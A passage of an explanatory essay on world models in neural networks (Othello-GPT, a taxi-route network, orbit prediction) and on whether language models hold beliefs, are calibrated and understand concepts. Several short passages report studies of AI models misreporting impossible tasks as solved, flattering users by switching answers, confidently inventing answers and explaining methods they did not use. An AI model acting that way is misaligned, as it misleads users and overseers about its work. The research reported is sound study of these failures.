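The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Nobody told the network the rules, or that there was a board, or that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible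 games, from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, while similar probes got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. The comparison matters because these probes were themselves small networks, and a powerful enough one might work out the board on its own. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% wrong.

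Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on these ownership labels got 99.6% of squares right.

Both teams also intervened on the internal board. Suppose C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty. Black can play E4 because this traps the disc on D4. If D4 were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row, and E4 would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. The researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented one disc differently, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors for that board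 from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training.

The internal board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it computes the full board. Late in a game, most squares are full and the remaining ones are more likely to be legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

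In Othello, the arrangement of the discs determines which moves can come next. Othello-GPT learned to represent that arrangement from the moves alone, and it correctly predicts what would follow if a disc were different. Goddu and colleagues could reply that it still has no concept of making something happen. They could also point out that a list of moves is a record of actions, unlike lights on a wall. But language models also learn from many records of actions, including recipes, experiments and repairs, so this second reply would not exclude them.

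### A taxi network's map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a street map from directions. They trained transformers on taxi rides through a version of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes between places, and another from routes that wandered at random. Given new pairs of places, the networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

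Vafa and colleagues argue that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. They imagine a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, that continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test. A taxi that goes north and then east may reach the same corner as one that goes east and then north. If both have the same destination, they can take the same routes from there, so a network with a proper map should accept the same continuations for both. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

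The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, which included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Keyon Vafa said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that the network "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

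Finally, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of rides that still followed a valid route.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on random routes succeeded only 51% of the time when 75% of its turns were replaced with the legal turn it rated least likely.

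### Looking inside the taxi network

These tests are based on the routes a network produces. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, instead examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and concluded that it does contain a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The results for streets were less clear. When they activated the representation of an intersection and gave the network a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets.

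They also tested whether the network uses the map. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the network's activity for the taxi's position with its activity for another intersection, from which a different move would lead to the destination. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with none without the replacement.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible routes instead to the network sometimes losing track of where the taxi is. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the representations overlap. The signal for the current position is normally clear, but it weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may output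 a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is. This mistake can happen even if the network's map is accurate.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of ordinary rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the team's version of the hardest detour test, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. Both gains support the team's explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so losing track of the position may not be the only problem.

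The networks trained on shortest routes seem to have no comparable map. In the smaller one, only 13% of intersections met the 90% standard. This fits their collapse in the detour tests and is unsurprising, since a network trained only on the best routes needs little information about the streets beside them. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on championship games did badly on their stricter tests and one trained on random games did well. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from.

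A network needs more than a good map to get a taxi to its destination. The random-route network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant places. They therefore recommend studying how well a network does each part of the job, instead of asking whether it has a world model.

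### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

Astronomy offers a famous case of accurate prediction without an explanation. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. We can also use the law to predict things that Kepler's ellipses don't determine, such as how the Earth would move if the sun suddenly became twice as heavy.

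In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions fit the data exactly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search on its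 predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network learns something new. A few examples never determine a single answer for all other cases, so every learner has to extrapolate in some way. Its tendency to extrapolate in one way and not another is its inductive bias. For Othello, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers assign each board a label, 0 or 1, at random. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
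2. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples.
3. They record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network extrapolates from the board, it should consistently give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not made the network more likely to extrapolate from the board.

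For the orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different situations, and its predictions for similar situations often differed.

Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found that the taxi network similarly groups intersections that allow the same turns but still represents each intersection, so a network can group places this way and still have a map. Training on Othello also helped with some new tasks. After fine-tuning to predict which player had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. The inductive bias probe shows what a network tends to rely on when it has few examples,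 but the network can represent more than that.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how Vafa and colleagues had written the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Tokens start out with random lists of numbers, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of a distance.

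Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to handle their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and trained linear probes to look for the parameters of the planet's ellipse, such as its length and width, and for the force on the planet.

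| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network represented Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly. With two, it represented Newton's force.

A standard formula for computing motion in small steps explains why two positions favour the force:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + a(x)Δt²

Here x(t) is the current position, x(t−1) the previous one, Δt the time between steps, and a(x) the acceleration at the current position. If no force acted on the planet, it would repeat its last movement, x(t) − x(t−1). Adding this to x(t) gives 2x(t) − x(t−1). Gravity then changes the result by a(x)Δt².

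Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make the acceleration 1 at that distance, and let Δt be 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0).

- Without gravity, its next position would be 2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) = (1.020, 0.199).
- Gravity pulls it towards the sun, so the acceleration is (−1, 0) and a(x)Δt² is (−0.040, 0).
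- The predicted position is (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true one to three decimal places.

The two positions supply everything in the formula except the acceleration, so the network has to learn how acceleration depends on position. For a planet of fixed mass, that is the same as learning how the force depends on position. A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

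Networks that fitted an ellipse to more past positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. These networks represented the force less accurately, which is a problem for the view that predicting well enough requires representing the cause. But the results also challenge Goddu and colleagues, because a network trained only to predict did come to represent the force when it had few past positions to use.

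The comparison with Newton has limits. Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they restricted the network to two positions. They also gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass in their simulations, where two positions would not have been enough, because it takes at least three to show how strongly the sun is pulling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe can find only what researchers already know to look for, and that their network contains information about the force but does not output Newton's equation.

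### What probes prove, and what counts as a world model

A successful probe doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned something, because the information may already be present in the input, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. For example, counting which words occur near each other in text gives a rough picture of which capitals belong to which countries. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could read geographical information from language models' activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg comment that it would take more work to show that the models had learned this structure instead of receiving it almost ready-made in the text.

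They also exclude information that the task itself requires, such as whether a review is positive when the network was trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. And they ask whether the information affects the output, which researchers can test only by intervening on the network. In one of their examples, a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive reviews when researchers fixed the unit at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another.

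By these standards, the evidence for Othello-GPT's board and the taxi network's map is good because intervening on each changed the output as expected. The evidence for Newton's force is weaker because it comes from probes alone.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) similarly warns against inferring that a network represents something just because its internal states have a matching structure. He holds that the match must also play the right role in what the network does.

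Researchers do not agree on what a world model is, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it by what is inside the network. In their view, a program that predicted tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table would have no model of the game. Vafa and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the taxi network, defined success by output. They count a network as having recovered the world if it accepts all the sequences that are possible in that world and no others, so a complete table would qualify. Model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding differ in the same way. The taxi network trained on random routes has a map that it uses, but it still produces some impossible routes, so it meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition but not Vafa and colleagues'.

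Some philosophers think that no world model could be enough for meaning. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls a world model "a representation without a practice", meaning the human practice of giving and assessing reasons. Every model leaves something out, and on this view only people can determine which omissions are acceptable. One reply is that training also sets a standard, since it penalizes the taxi network for predicting turns that the streets do not allow. But people chose that standard, so the reply is unlikely to satisfy anyone who holds this view. Finding a more accurate map inside a network would not answer their objection, which is about what makes a representation right or wrong.

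### Do the results apply to large language models?

All of these networks were small and learned only one subject. A small network's failure to discover Newton's law from coordinates is weak evidence about a large language model, which has read the law in many textbooks. Othello-GPT's success also does not show that a large model represents most of what it reads about. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, could also learn the layout of the Othello board. But they had trained the models on Othello, so the result doesn't show what such models usually learn from ordinary text.

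Some direct evidence about general models comes from a 2024 paper in which Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and checked whether it accepted the same further statements after each set. It scored only 0.21 out of 1, a clear sign of inconsistency, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

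In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 points and the strength of the force on the planet at 10 of them, without saying what the force numbers represented, and asked for the other 440 numbers. The models' answers were mostly poor for the five solar systems tested. Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could have checked it by multiplying each given number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, which should give about the same result each time.

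These models can all state Newton's law, but they failed to apply it when nothing in the prompt suggested a force. The test covered only a few solar systems, and it does not show whether a hint would have helped. Beckmann and colleagues mention a similar result from a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, in which models learned a representation from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use it when a task required it.

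Other evidence is more favourable. Vafa mentions that language models can give the correct order for stacking a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, although that exact question was presumably not in their training data. Still, he described their world models as "lacking" in 2025. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models represent spatial relations in a form that linear methods can find.

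Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a general-purpose system has, at best, a set of local world models, each of which works only for certain subjects or situations. According to Yildirim and Paul, one reason to expect this is that detailed world models take a lot of computation to use, so a network may use them only where common tasks require it. If so, a large model might have a good world model for one subject and almost none for another, and success with the marble and the beach ball would be weak evidence that it could solve the seating puzzles.

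### People with partial theories

People also make good predictions from theories that are incomplete or false, as Kepler did. Animal breeders noticed patterns in how offspring inherit traits long before Gregor Mendel developed a theory of genetics. Newton's theory is not exactly right either. Le Verrier, who had used it to find Neptune, applied the same method to a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit and wrongly concluded that there must be another planet near the sun. Explaining the irregularity required Albert Einstein's theory of gravity.

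Kepler understood more about how planets move than someone with only a table of their past positions, and less than Newton. A network that represents a planet's ellipse could have a similar intermediate understanding. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits compares less well with Kepler, because its predictions of force implied a different law for each sample of solar systems, whereas his laws were the same for every planet.

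People can also test their theories by looking for what the theories predict. Astronomers searched for Le Verrier's second planet and failed to find it, which gave them reason to doubt his explanation. The networks in these experiments could not make such a search. They learned from data that someone else had chosen. The taxi networks show how much that choice matters, since the one trained only on the shortest routes could not find its way after a few detours.

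## Whether a model knows what it correctly states

Listeners usually assume that a person who states a law correctly believes it and could apply it, but neither assumption is safe with a language model. A model might state a fact without believing anything, and knowledge as traditionally defined requires belief. A model might also define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. For example, leading language models can state Newton's law of gravity, but three of them mostly failed to use it when Vafa and colleagues gave them planetary data without saying that some of the numbers were forces.

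### Shanahan's argument

Suppose someone gives a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that this person is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle". If the text is about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, a good answer is "the Shire", which exists only in fiction. The model produces all three answers in the same way, although people treat them very differently.

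Shanahan concludes that knowing which words follow others is not the same as knowing facts. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that they could know. A model may contain a lot of knowledge without believing any of it, as an encyclopedia does.

This argument is about the bare model, which only takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. A chatbot built around the model at least does something, so it makes sense to ask whether the chatbot has beliefs. In 2022 Shanahan still answered no for a simple chatbot, because he thinks something counts as a belief about the world only if its holder can revise it in light of evidence from the world. Suppose Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob could look at a map or ask someone else, and change his mind if he was wrong. A simple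 chatbot can give the same answer but has no way to check it.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a next-token predictor could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he was only asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word applies most clearly to people and animals, whose behavior changes when they find something out. Unlike a simple chatbot, a person can look to see whether a pot is full of water. The word becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, web search, the ability to run programs and eventually a body. By this standard, many current products are much better candidates for having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022. For example, an agent can run a program, see it fail and correct what it said about the program.

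Shanahan's 2022 paper also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that Shanahan confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution favored people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth on many subjects because it is useful. A network might also track the truth because that helps it predict text. Researchers can test whether it does by examining the network's internal workings.

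### Signals of truth inside a network

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which identified true statements from a small model's internal activity with 94% accuracy, is one sign that networks track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think that accuracy alone is not enough for a belief, and propose four standards that a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right on subjects about which the model should be well informed.
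- Coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on related sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".
- Uniformity: the same signal works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the signal when it produces text.

Their earlier work shows why accuracy can mislead. They tested probes that had classified simple statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that matched truth only in the original sentences. A probe could fail in the same way if it detected some other property, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online.

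*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the trouble with "not" depends on which of a network's successive layers researchers probe. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labelled the negated versions backwards. In the middle layers, they handled both. But probes trained on simple facts worked less well when checking a sentence took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Similarly, most people couldn't tell at a glance whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 is true, though they could work it out.

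The evidence for uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of statement, about definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, even though the fictional truths included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". This partly supports Shanahan, since a signal that treats Frodo and the boiling point of water alike may only track what is written in the relevant texts. However, people who don't think Frodo existed also say it is true that he carried the ring.

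The same probes failed on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked again with an invented user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. On the cases where the model switched to the user's answer, the probes scored about 0.55. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true or honest statement above a false or dishonest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on examples of sycophancy did detect it, so the model's activity differed when it switched, but not in the way that usually separates true statements from false ones.

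Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these signals. Changing the model's activity along a signal specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while changing it along the general signal made performance slightly worse. The narrower signals are therefore better candidates for beliefs than the general one.

### When a model plays a part

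Language models can also play characters who believe false things. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the truth signal changes with the character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

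After training on 300 answers in character, the model played its parts convincingly, but its score for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When researchers had it assert one of these falsehoods and then questioned it, it defended the claim only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, training the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended such claims 62% of the time.

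These results are evidence against the idea that a model's only views are those of the character it is playing. A model can say something false in character while its internal signal still mostly marks the statement as false.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, not whether the model believes it. That would support Shanahan's position. Popular misconceptions would be a good test, because they are false but people often write them down. For simple facts, though, the evidence already makes it hard to maintain that nothing inside a model could be sensitive to truth. Whether such a signal is a belief depends partly on how much a belief must affect what the model does, and the general signal seems to have little effect.

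### Does confidence match accuracy?

People who know a subject well usually have some idea of how likely they are to be right. Researchers test models for this by asking them to state their confidence in each answer. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it rates at 90% confidence are correct, and similarly at other confidence levels.

Calibration varies widely, even among leading models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In one version of the test, its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same version.

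*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for many models. The gap was about 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 for GPT-5. A human tester had the smallest gap.

A model can often be wrong and still be fairly well calibrated, as long as it is less confident when it is wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, but the difference between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 13 points, among the three smallest of the models tested. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence, the difference was less than one point.

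Some models can also partly predict their success on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. When a random conjecture it settled is compared with a random one it did not, there is a 71% chance that it had given the settled one the higher probability. It could not have relied on memory of published solutions, since the conjectures were open.

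A process reliabilist counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good calibration is useful on this view because it would let a model separate the answers it produces reliably from those it does not. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were right, so its poor calibration does not show that it knew nothing. But its stated confidence would give a user little help in finding the wrong answers.

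### Why models invent answers

Models sometimes invent things, such as titles of nonexistent articles. Farrell and colleagues took this as a sign that models have no conception of truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it differently, comparing models to students who guess in an exam.

Some errors begin in pretraining. A model that cannot distinguish true statements on a subject from plausible false ones will sometimes produce the false ones. For example, no general rule would help a model work out a minor poet's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well will invent some facts even under ideal conditions. Later training can reduce the problem but often makes calibration worse.

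Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep inventing answers because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores slightly better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score 1/365 − 364/365 on average, or about −0.99, which is much worse than the zero for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the developers of existing tests to change the scoring.

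If this explanation is right, an invented answer shows that the model lacks that fact, but not that it is indifferent to truth in general. A student who guesses one date in a history exam may know all the others. The explanation would also make a model's confident tone poor evidence of knowledge, because training may have rewarded that tone whether or not the model had the answer.

Models also sometimes report that they have solved a task when there is reason to think they noticed it was impossible, as *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes. Some current models usually avoid this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 or 29 of 30 flawed problems on each of three occasions, and Claude Opus 5 rejected between 23 and 29.

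### Beliefs under pressure

Most people would never give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. If they could not answer a clever argument against it, they would assume that the argument was wrong. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models protect such beliefs in the same way, using five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

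In each conversation, the researchers contradicted one of the claims and then tried 20 kinds of pressure, none of which included evidence against it. Some were personal, such as telling the model that friends should trust each other. Others were philosophical, such as getting the model to admit that its convictions only reflect statistics in its training data and then arguing that it cannot be sure about the Moon landings.

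All eight models available in October 2025 gave way at some point, and some said outright that the Earth is flat. Eight successors from February 2026 did better, and some rejected the personal appeals. But all eight eventually gave way too, mainly to philosophical arguments.

The argument about training data resembles Shanahan's, but accepting it is no reason to doubt arithmetic. A person could admit they can't justify a belief and still keep it. None of the models did this when they gave in.

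Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way even if it only suspended judgment, and even if it did so in just one of five runs. A model that gives way in 10% of conversations would do so at least once in five about 41% of the time. They also didn't test any people. And a model may have gone along with the user without any change in its truth signal, as when it plays Darwin. Sokol and colleagues suggest looking inside a model at the moment it gives way, which would help distinguish a change of belief from mere agreement.

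### Potemkin understanding

Teachers rarely need many questions to tell whether a pupil has grasped a concept. Suppose people only ever misunderstood haikus by thinking that the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. A teacher would then only need to ask how many syllables the middle line has, since anyone who said 7 would have the right idea. A language model might say 7 and still write middle lines of 6 or 9 syllables.

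Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this idea to question whether exams designed for people are valid tests of models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation of the concept is correct. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but labels other examples incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, settlements that were only facades.

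Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used definitions as the first test of understanding, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then measured the potemkin rate, the share of questions about using a concept that a model got wrong after defining it correctly. For classification questions, where guessing is right half the time, they doubled this share so that a rate of 1 corresponds to chance performance.

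| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, though it recognized the mistake when asked about the result. A person who could explain the scheme and hear the mistake would be unlikely to choose that word.

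The models also contradicted themselves. GPT-4o had to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what it had written. Its classification disagreed with its original answer in about 32% of cases, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini.

In another test, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then made up a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they are third cousins, since the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both. But when the researchers showed Claude this answer in a new query, Claude rejected it.

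### How serious are these failures?

The study has no human comparison group, which is a major weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make, and the rhyme is a convincing example. Other tasks were harder, such as spotting psychological biases in long Reddit posts, where the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. An expert who disagreed with the other two would also have been marked wrong, and people who can define a bias often fail to notice it.

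Some questions also tested more than the concept, such as by asking for an example of a paradox that used no adjectives, or a game whose equilibrium had a given probability. A model may fail such a task through carelessness or bad arithmetic. Rhyme depends on sound, which these models learn about mainly from text, so a bad rhyme may be partly like miscounting the letters in "strawberry". This does not fully explain GPT-4o's failure, because it afterwards correctly classified its words as not rhyming.

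Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that giving one correct definition is too weak a test of understanding. They also required models to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether the models could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement helped only modestly. But if a model had to answer all ten correctly, one that was right 90% of the time on each question would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Understanding comes in degrees, and such a model might still understand the concept fairly well.

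The models are also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2026. Other studies have found similar gaps between describing a task and doing it. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for graduate students. The models were close to expert level at working out what a problem required, but typically scored 2 or 3 out of 10 for writing code and checking results. Larger models had much the same weakness.

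A model can also do a task correctly but explain it wrongly, as when Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but described a method it had not used. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports both this pattern and its reverse. When models chose settings to make programs run faster, their choices often worked but their explanations were wrong, and their actions scored 31 percentage points higher than their explanations. When they chose settings for training a neural network, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their explanations scored 30 points higher. The study covers only two kinds of task, but its results fit Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it.

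The best evidence about newer models comes from *HearsayBench*, a test of practical advice. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances limit what they can do, without stating those limits outright. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses this may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on how well they grasped each person's situation and whether the person could follow their advice.

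Every model scored lower for workable advice than for grasping situations, by 24% on average. The gap was 37% for a Llama model, 26% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for grasping situations and 4.17 for workable advice. The two scores measure different tasks, so part of the gap may exist because good advice is harder to give, for people as well. Still, the gap is much smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-5.5, which suggests that it is not a fixed feature of language models.

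The safety of the advice improved less. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged only 3.08 out of 5 for avoiding advice that could get the person hurt, arrested or punished by their family or employer, and no model did better. A model may understand someone's situation and suggest steps they can take, but overlook the harm those steps could cause them.

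## Reliability in unfamiliar situations

Many people who think AI systems understand nothing expect them to fail as soon as conditions change. This is often reasonable. A cook who follows a recipe without understanding it, for example, may not know what to do when an ingredient is missing. But a system can be reliable without understanding anything, and people can make mistakes about things they understand.

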